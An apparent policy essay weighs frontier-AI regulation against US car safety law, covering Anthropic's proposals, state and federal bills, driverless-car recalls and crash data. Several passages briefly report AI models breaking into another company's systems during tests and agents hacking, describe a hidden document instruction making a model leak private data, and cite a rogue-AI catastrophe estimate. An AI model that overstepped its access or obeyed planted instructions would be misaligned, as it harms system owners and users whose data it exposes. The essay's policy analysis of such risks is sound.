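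This strongly supports the second premise, because a company that wanted to be careful gave up a promise for the reason the example predicts. But according to the same policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic expected that it might lose its customers if it paused, which is weaker evidence than if it had paused and lost them. A company that wants to drop a burdensome promise also has an interest in blaming its competitors.

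Anthropic had another reason for its new policy besides competition. In the announcement, it admits that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds it had set (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A law binding every developer would remove the fear of falling behind, but regulators would have the same difficulty measuring the danger.

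Companies have adopted some safeguards despite competition. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, and it found the cost reasonable. Some other companies built similar filters. Anthropic worries that some of the next levels of protection may be impossible for any developer to achieve alone.

Some of Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors. If it has strong evidence that every rival near the frontier can make a convincing case for safety, it will delay its own models until it can make one too. This resembles the two companies that stay careful by watching each other, and it has the same weakness, because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to judge its rivals. Laws that make developers publish their safety practices could therefore support voluntary restraint too. Anthropic's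 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### Pauses and promises

Events in the summer of 2026 count against the simplest version of the argument. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at the time, so a delay could have been especially expensive.

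More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. The companies in the two-company example would make the same request, because a common rule would leave both better off.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without a law requiring it. But they came after the incidents, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". This evidence suggests that companies can take precautions despite competition, but that competition limits the precautions they will promise in advance.

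Voluntary commitments are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic keeps a public page on how it is meeting its own, but the company decides what to include and what counts as progress. Some promises include a number that outsiders can check. OpenAI promised 20 per cent of its computing power for safety, and by Arbel's account it fell far short. A vague promise to take safety seriously is much easier to keep, and an audit would reveal little about it unless somebody first decided what the company had to achieve.

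### Amodei's proposal

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues for binding rules and explains why Anthropic had previously asked only for laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law would probably have created useless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He also accepts the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Chisholm still gives much the same reasons for going slowly.

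Amodei thinks the evidence has since changed. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, convinced him that frontier models are a real danger to computer security, and he believes biological dangers may soon follow. He now compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", technologies that the economy needs but that can kill many people if companies design them badly.

Of these three products, Amodei bases his proposal on aircraft. He wants a qualified third party to test the most powerful AI models, and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release that poses unacceptable risks. This is essentially pre-market approval, which US car law does not require because it lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Cars therefore support his claim that dangerous products need rules, but are not a precedent for the kind of rule he wants.

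In a framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the rules cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 (ten million billion billion) calculations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with a very capable model but little money would be exempt. Anthropic also suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make sense, because dangerous models may come to need fewer calculations to train.

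The obligations concern four risks:

- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could make the other three worse

Covered developers would publish a safety plan, certify every year that they had followed it, and report on all four risks at least every six months. They would also have to tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

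An independent evaluator with no financial interest in an AI developer would examine the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted reports and publish a review. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic proposes that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

The framework offers lawmakers options for blocking models, some milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could let the agency act only on listed grounds, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could require it to go to court first. Under that version, a developer, unlike an aircraft maker, would not need a certificate before every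 release. The yearly certification looks more like car law, as does Anthropic's view that complying with the rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Congress took the same position on cars in 1966.

Amodei does not want more regulation everywhere, and he worries that drug regulators will be too slow to approve treatments AI helps discover. But he thinks the rules for AI itself may one day have to go further, if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

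### Who gains from the rules

A leading company may gain from rules like these. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and regular risk reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't publish them. Anthropic also plans to spend substantial money promoting its proposals. In December 2026 Amodei announced that he would campaign for strong AI laws, and Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, objected that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. Massie's remarks appear in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

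One reply is that a good rule can benefit companies too. In the two-company example, the fine raises each company's profit from 6 to 10 and protects outsiders from harm. A company's support for a law is therefore weak evidence of whether the law is good. A more useful test is how the law would affect a third company trying to enter the market. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt a small newcomer, but a fast-growing one would have to pay for evaluators and reports just as it began to challenge the leaders.

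Anthropic also defended the power to block models while the government was using a similar power against it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). This is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere, although a company facing an improvised ban has an obvious reason to prefer one with written rules and a right of appeal.

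### The law in 2026 and the car standards

A federal car standard is binding and public, and it requires a measurable result. The government buys cars itself and checks whether they comply. No American AI rule has all these features.

| Rule | Binding? | What a company does | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal car standards | Yes | Certifies that each vehicle meets published limits | NHTSA tests cars it buys from dealers |
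| Executive order, June 2026 | No | May give the government a model to review before release | The National Security Agency runs classified tests |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publishes a safety plan and reports serious incidents within 15 days | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publishes a safety plan and reports serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit required |
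| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Publishes a safety plan and reports serious incidents | Yearly audit from 2028, which the developer pays for |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. By August companies had agreed to a voluntary arrangement under the order, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public could not learn which models it covered or who would get early access to them. A carmaker, by contrast, can read Standard 208 and challenge a new standard in court.

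Ten days after signing the order, the government in effect took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market using export controls rather than a safety law. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. These controls barred foreign users, even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign users, so it withdrew the model from everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

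Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls this a de facto licensing system, built on powers not designed for AI and with no due process for the company. The episode weakens the idea that America can choose between regulating AI and leaving it to the market. Even without a safety law, the government blocked a model, which it never does to a new car before sale. The company could not have read the rules beforehand, and neither could any other.

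The state laws are public and binding. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But these laws mainly require disclosure. California requires a developer to explain how it deals with catastrophic risks but doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A similar car law would have required General Motors to publish its policy on steering columns without limiting the force to the driver's chest.

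A company can comply with such a law and reveal very little. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which satisfies California's law with a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms. Bullock approves of the law's light touch but regards such limited disclosure as a drawback.

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding, because the developers they audit choose and pay them. He attributes this problem more to the state's limited resources than to the drafting of the law. NHTSA avoids it by buying the cars and selecting the laboratories itself.

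*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state AI bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. Such laws can still require the least careful companies to do what the others do. The first car standards also drew on existing ones, and the government later tightened them.

The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and it is broader than the American laws because it covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring. In 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk uses like these. For frontier models, the Act's code of practice relies heavily on the developer's own safety plan, as the state laws do. European authorities approve each new type of car before sale, but the Act does not require them to approve a frontier model.

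### Congress has yet to act

Two attempts at a federal law reached the drafting or negotiation stage in 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give a federal AI centre $100 million a year and the power to license auditors and set minimum standards for developers' safety documents. Bullock considers it the best federal plan so far but opposes the current version. One gap is that the draft does not clearly state what happens when an auditor finds a company's safeguards inadequate.

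Bullock objects mainly to the draft's three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Car law is narrower, since it overrides state rules only where a federal standard already exists. Bullock thinks courts would probably read the AI draft as overriding more than the state safety laws it is meant to replace.

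In September, senators discussed a stricter plan that, like Amodei's proposal, would go beyond car law. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) identifies the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The plan would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

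Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In early December, Newsweek reported that members of Congress were preparing to try again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Two Democrats and a Republican were forming a House group on AI safety, and Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee like the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 per cent of Americans also wanted safety guardrails for AI. But a new law would normally need the president's signature, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation.

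## The case for rules made sector by sector, and the test of driverless cars

Existing regulators already oversee many of the products that use AI, and would do so even if Congress never passed a law on AI itself. Supporters of sector-specific rules want to build on this. They argue that the danger of an AI system depends on its use, and that the regulator in each field already knows what can go wrong there. They doubt that a single agency for all AI could understand surgery, lending, aviation and road traffic. Many of them would welcome new rules, so they disagree with Amodei mostly about what the rules should apply to.

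### Motors, blenders and cars

Jensen Huang made this argument briefly in a talk at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. He expects AI to reach the public as products and services that agencies already regulate. NHTSA would evaluate AI in cars, the Federal Aviation Administration would evaluate it in aircraft, and the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate it in things people consume. He rejected a "universal, galactic, planetary" system for all AI, arguing that nobody could know enough to run it.

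Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, gave the US Senate a more careful version of the argument in late 2023. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes a technology, which has many uses, from an application, which does a particular job. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car that contains one is an application. An official can list the benefits and risks of an application.

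A 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower motor could each run the machinery in a laboratory that makes biological weapons, or drive a dangerous medical device, though the larger one can do more damage. Ng concluded that governments should regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons, not motors. He therefore objected to a White House order that used the amount of computation that went into making an AI model as a measure of its risk. The same objection applies to Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 calculations.

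Ng wanted binding rules for applications, and stricter ones for those with more users. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more false information than a research project with 100 volunteers, and its owner can better afford lawyers. He also wanted large platforms to give officials, academics and journalists enough information to spot problems early.

The comparison with cars can support sector-by-sector rules. NHTSA regulates vehicles, not engines or steel in general. A steel mill does not have to show that its steel will protect a driver's chest. The carmaker has to build a car that keeps the readings on a crash-test dummy below the legal limits, and it may use any steel that achieves this. The same steel goes into bridges and surgical instruments, which other authorities oversee. People who cite car law as a precedent for regulating frontier models are therefore relying on the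 example of an agency that regulates only one use of many general materials.

But NHTSA sets standards for some components, including tyres and seat belts, and Congress passed a law on brake fluid four years before it passed one on whole cars. Brake fluid has one main job, and bad fluid is dangerous in any car. Steel is different because its dangers depend on what someone builds from it. A frontier model resembles both in some ways. Bad medical advice from a model matters mainly if people use it for medicine, but a model that will coach anyone through growing a pathogen is dangerous before anyone builds an application. Ng's comparison with a motor misses this second danger, because a motor cannot give instructions.

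There is also an engineering argument for checking the finished product. Developers of automated driving sometimes start with a general model and then train it further for their own task (fine-tuning). Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, point out that fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour, so earlier safety tests no longer hold. Somebody has to test the finished system again, on the data it will meet on the road. Certifying the general model could not replace that test, although it might catch a flaw the carmaker would not think to look for.

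### Regulating use and regulating development

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) contrasts the European Union's "horizontal" law, which applies one set of duties to all high-risk AI, with the "context-specific" approach of the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Switzerland. Park prefers the context-specific approach. A self-driving car mainly raises questions of safety and a program that sorts job applicants mainly raises questions of fairness, so he sees little reason to make both comply with every rule on safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy.

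The British government wrote in a 2023 white paper, "We will not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies." Existing regulators would instead look at the likely outcomes of AI in each application. Britain still had no general AI law in December 2026, but in November 2023 it launched an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, whatever people use them for. The leading example of the sector-specific approach therefore also has a central body for frontier models, although the institute tests and studies them rather than licensing them.

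Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US under secretary for science, defends a similar division of labour in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. He accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending, medicine and vehicles, and notes that they have begun to. But he thinks they cannot control the development of more capable models, for three reasons.

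Inspectors would struggle to see what developers were doing. A country that enriches uranium needs large plants and materials that others can monitor, but a computer cluster training an AI model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. Governments would also have strong motives to cheat, because advanced AI brings military as well as economic power. Koonin compares this with climate agreements, which many countries signed and then fell short of. Restraint would also be unpopular at home. Most people would notice no loss from giving up nuclear weapons, but slowing AI could mean slower progress on cancer tests, crop yields and weather forecasts.

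These are good reasons to doubt a worldwide treaty, but they are weaker objections to a national law on products. A Japanese carmaker has to meet the FMVSS to sell in America, and Congress could likewise set conditions for any model sold to American customers, wherever the developer trained it. Koonin warns that a laboratory unhappy with such rules could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download. Moving abroad would not help a company that still wanted American customers, but publishing the model would expose a gap in the law, since nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers.

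### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's plan for AI prescriptions shows how closely a sector regulator can fit its rules to one use. In October 2026 the state authorised Nolla Health to let its AI write initial prescriptions for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The app produces a treatment plan 10 to 15 minutes later, with a prescription if appropriate. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app treats only mild or moderate acne, prescribes only creams and other treatments for the skin's surface, and refers severe cases to a doctor.

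The doctors' role shrinks in three stages, which Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes as follows.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
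| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

To reach the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events.

If the treatment seriously harmed 3 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm among the first 100 would be about 5 per cent (0.97 to the power of 100). A first stage with no serious harm is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 3 per cent, and the same result over 500 patients is good evidence that it is below 0.6 per cent. That may be enough for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but it would be far too little for a drug that can stop the heart. Choosing the right number of patients takes medical knowledge, as supporters of sector-specific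 rules would expect.

Utah's contract with Nolla, the Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is equally specific. It runs for 12 months, relaxes certain rules only for the acne service, and leaves all other laws in force. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, or advertise the arrangement as a state endorsement.

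Utah had this much control because the law already reserved prescribing for licensed professionals. The company needed the state's permission to begin, so the state could attach conditions. Most software needs no such permission. Even here, the sector regulator worked with a general AI office. The state's side of the contract includes both the division that licenses professionals and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which negotiates such agreements across fields.

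Some doctors want a stricter test for AI prescribing. In January, Utah began an earlier pilot in which an AI renewed existing prescriptions. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania responded that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. According to Sunil, he and other experts do not necessarily oppose AI prescribing but think it should meet standards comparable to those for doctors, who train for years and pass examinations.

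### When the car is also the driver

Driverless cars are a harder test of the sector-specific approach. The test is fair because NHTSA has had half a century to learn its field. The agency developed its standards around a human driver. It wrote the brake standard for cars with a foot pedal and the rear visibility standard for cars with mirrors.

Tesla's Cybercab has no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after self-certifying that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the car. One could argue that a rule about mirrors has no purpose when nobody is driving, or that a car without mirrors breaks the rule. Under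 self-certification, the maker decides first, and the agency checks that decision when the cars may already be carrying passengers.

A maker can avoid the argument by asking NHTSA for a temporary exemption, for example by showing that its vehicle is as safe overall as one that complies. When Congress debated driverless cars in 2017, an exemption normally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, largely avoided the problem by fitting its system to cars that still had steering wheels and pedals.

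The crash standards do not test whether a car stops at a red light. American states have traditionally regulated driving by testing and licensing drivers and fining people who break traffic laws. In a driverless car, software makes the decisions, so how the car is driven becomes a question about the product. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the Senate that driverless car companies should count as the drivers. Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, adds that local officials want to be able to ticket these companies for moving violations like anyone else.

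### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA can act without a standard for driving software because the recall law covers any safety defect. In October 2025 it opened an investigation, without needing an AI law, into 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a system that steers and brakes but requires a human to supervise it. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated the software the week the investigation opened. The agency could demand a recall if it found an unreasonable risk to safety.

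Members of the public can also start the process by petition. In September 2026 someone sent NHTSA three links to videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit near schools. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a file in October to decide whether to grant the petition. The document lists no crashes or injuries, and the allegation remains unproven.

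Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo wrote new software, said that every affected car had it by mid-November, and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. A year later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car drove on while a pupil was crossing the street. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied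 that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department found that three had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury from its cars driving into closed lanes.

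Days later, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it filed.

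These cases partly support the sector-specific approach, because officials who understood school buses and freeway closures noticed specific faults and could respond under existing law. But thousands of Waymo cars can share the same fault, whereas a human driver who passes a school bus makes an individual mistake. Depending on its quality, a software update can correct all the cars within days or leave them all dangerous.

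### How often driverless cars crash

An investigation can show that a fault exists without showing whether the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The 58 reports about Tesla's system came from a fleet of 2.88 million cars, but nobody can calculate a useful incident rate without knowing how far those cars had driven and how many incidents went unreported.

In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and researchers have since used the reports to better compare driverless cars with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) counts Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 in trips with nobody at the wheel. It compares them with a human crash rate calculated from police reports and official mileage, and matched to the places, road types and vehicle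 types in Waymo's service. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The biggest improvement was at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes with other vehicles was 96 per cent lower. Allowing for chance, the true figure probably lies between 87 and 99 per cent.

The difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers worked for Waymo, and police reports miss many human crashes, so the human crash rate depends partly on an estimate of the missing ones. That rate also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the study compares Waymo with average driving rather than with a careful, sober person in a new car. The study covers ordinary streets, not the freeways where California found faults in 2026, and a good record for Waymo is no evidence about Tesla.

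The study also could not show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so average drivers would have about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for the acne patients, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to give good evidence that it causes fewer deaths than average drivers do.

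### Did caution cost lives?

In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer say they believe that delay in Congress has already done great harm. They begin with the 278,000 people who died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. In 2017 two bills, the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, would have created a federal framework for judging driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Both failed after safety campaigners, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed them. Frazier and Thierer do not blame the opponents for every later death, but they write of an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress would have saved. They fear that AI laws will do the same kind of damage.

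The size of that graveyard depends on how much the cars would have driven. If they had covered 1 per cent of all American miles in those seven years and cut deaths on those miles by 80 per cent, they would have saved about 2,200 lives, a strong reason to pass a law. But Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so 1 per cent is over 30 billion. By January 2025, Waymo had driven a total of 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel. The bills could have removed legal obstacles but could not have made the technology ready. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Frazier and Thierer say there was clear evidence in 2017 that driverless cars were safer than the average human in many situations, but they name no study.

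Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, had already disputed their main premise. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors. The NHTSA report behind the common claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain, which might also include bad lighting or road design. Her clearest example of a programming error is a driverless taxi from the company Cruise that hit the back of a bendy bus in March 2023. Its software had predicted the position of the rear as if the bus were an ordinary one, and had rejected the laser readings that showed the true position.

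If Cummings meant that driverless cars are no safer overall, Kusano and colleagues' results count against her. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the later study found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse. Her other complaint is more troubling for supporters of sector-specific rules. She thought too few people at NHTSA and in the state transport departments understood the technology well enough to regulate it. An agency with deep knowledge of steering columns may know very little about neural networks. Cummings did not want a ban or a pause, and thought better pay and links with universities could attract the experts regulators need.

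Smith accepts that automated driving could save lives but denies that caution about it explains America's road deaths. He told the Senate in February 2026 that people are dying because the country is careless about road safety in general. Driving in America is twice as deadly as in Canada or Australia, and as a South Carolinian he is ten times as likely to die in a crash as his friends in Britain. "These countries aren't hiding some vast secret fleet of AVs [automated vehicles]," he said. The comparison shows that there were other ways to save many of the 278,000, but delay could still have done harm, since a country could have had both safer roads and driverless cars.

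Smith also opposes overriding the states, and he calls NHTSA a tiny agency without the resources for its work. California's action on the freeways supports his view, because the state moved before Waymo filed the federal recalls. Frazier and Thierer anticipate this objection, arguing that the 2017 bills would have covered only the design, construction and performance of the vehicles and left the rules of the road to the states. That line is hard to draw for a driverless car, because a car that enters a closed lane breaks a rule of the road as a result of its design.

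### Dangers that belong to no sector

Someone might use a general chatbot to find a way into a water company's computers, or to solve a problem in growing a dangerous virus. The chatbot is neither a medical device nor a car, so no agency on Huang's list has an obvious duty to step in. Ng would regulate the weapon rather than the model. But building a biological weapon is already a crime, and a law against the final act gives the model's developer little reason to make the earlier steps harder.

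A second difficulty is that many businesses build on the same few models. A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' notes, while a bank uses the same one to answer customers and a carmaker uses it to run a voice assistant. If a hidden instruction in a document can make that model reveal private information, all three are exposed. Each regulator may see only one small incident in its own field and miss the pattern. Waymo's recalls were a simpler case of a shared fault, because NHTSA had authority over all 4,488 cars. No sector regulator could order one repair for every product that relies on a frontier model. This is partly why Amodei's proposal and the state laws on frontier AI apply to the developer.

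Ng argued in 2023 that the government should find out how serious such dangers are before making rules for them. He wanted Congress to pay for experts at the national standards institute, the Department of Energy and other agencies to list the steps leading to each catastrophe and estimate the chance of each step. As an illustration, he gave a leading AI system less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a goal that meant wiping out humanity, other systems less than a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop it, and the rogue system less than a 1 in 100 chance of gaining the means to do it. Multiplied together, these estimates put the chance of such a catastrophe below 1 in 10 million over a century.

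The method is useful, but its result can be wrong if the systems share flaws. If the leading systems learned from similar data by similar methods, whatever corrupted the first might also affect the ones meant to stop it. If their chance of failing were then 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the result would rise fiftyfold, to 1 in 200,000. Ng also expected AI to help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, although he conceded that a hostile state could outmatch a small bank. OpenAI's models have since broken into another company's systems during a test, which makes his view harder to accept.

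Security agencies can do some of this work. Under the executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency tests models that developers choose to submit. Koonin notes that, by its own terms, the order does not authorize compulsory licensing, so the testers may find a danger but have no power to keep the model off the market.

Despite his distinction between use and development, Koonin wants officials who specialise in AI to regulate developers. Frontier laboratories operating in the United States would keep detailed records of what their models can do, how safety tests turned out and what went wrong, and open these to a designated government body. Like a bank examiner, that body would stay in regular contact with the laboratories and could require them to fix problems. Unlike Amodei, Koonin rejects approval before release, which he thinks implies a power to stop capable models that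 no single country has.

Koonin favours a narrower law for biological weapons. Some companies make DNA to order, and governments could require all of them to check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The check works whichever model the customer used and wherever its developer trained it. But he warns that AI may help people design new sequences that are not on the list. Cyberattacks offer no similar point of control, since an attacker can write malicious code without ordering anything from a supplier. For these, he advises strengthening the power grid and other critical systems on the assumption that attackers will have capable models.

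## What made cars safer

In 1966 crashes killed about 5.5 people for every 100 million miles Americans drove. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10, the second lowest on record, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). People who want binding AI rules credit the 1966 law with much of this 80 per cent fall, while people who trust the market credit inventors and buyers. The causes are hard to separate because they depended on one another. A seat belt saves a life only if a carmaker fits it and somebody wears it.

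### Ford's safety campaign

The industry's belief that safety does not sell comes largely from one advertising campaign. Ford gave its 1956 models stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to give way in a crash, and offered padding and seat belts as extras. It raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent and set aside a third of the total for safety. Chevrolet, its main rival, mostly advertised power and styling, and outsold Ford. In January 1956 Ford's managers told their publicity staff to play safety down. *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note by The Henry Ford museum on one of the advertisements, records that promoting safety did not increase sales.

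In *Seat Belts*, a history written for NHTSA, Ronan (1979) argues that Ford's 1956 safety campaign worked. Ford's sales fell by 25.5 per cent that year, but the industry's fell by 26.6 per cent, so Ford's share of the market rose slightly. Chevrolet had also just restyled its cars, while Ford had hardly changed its own. One Ford buyer in seven ordered belts and 45 per cent ordered padding, whereas only 4 per cent had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers who were used to orders of about 50 a month.

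Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's allegation that General Motors executives pressed Ford to drop the campaign because talk of crashes might put people off driving. If that is true, Ford's decision had little to do with its customers.

These figures are good evidence that some people would pay for safety. But six out of seven Ford buyers declined seat belts in the year Ford promoted them hardest, and across the industry only about 5 to 7 per cent of buyers ordered them. Those buyers could not tell a good belt from a bad one. In 1956 Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands and found that 26 failed its minimum requirements, including belts sold as options on new Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' association had opposed a plan for a common standard, calling it premature.

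Ronan calculates that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years. The figure is almost certainly far too high, because it is based on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year and on the assumption that people would have worn them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of the belts.

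### Volvo's belt

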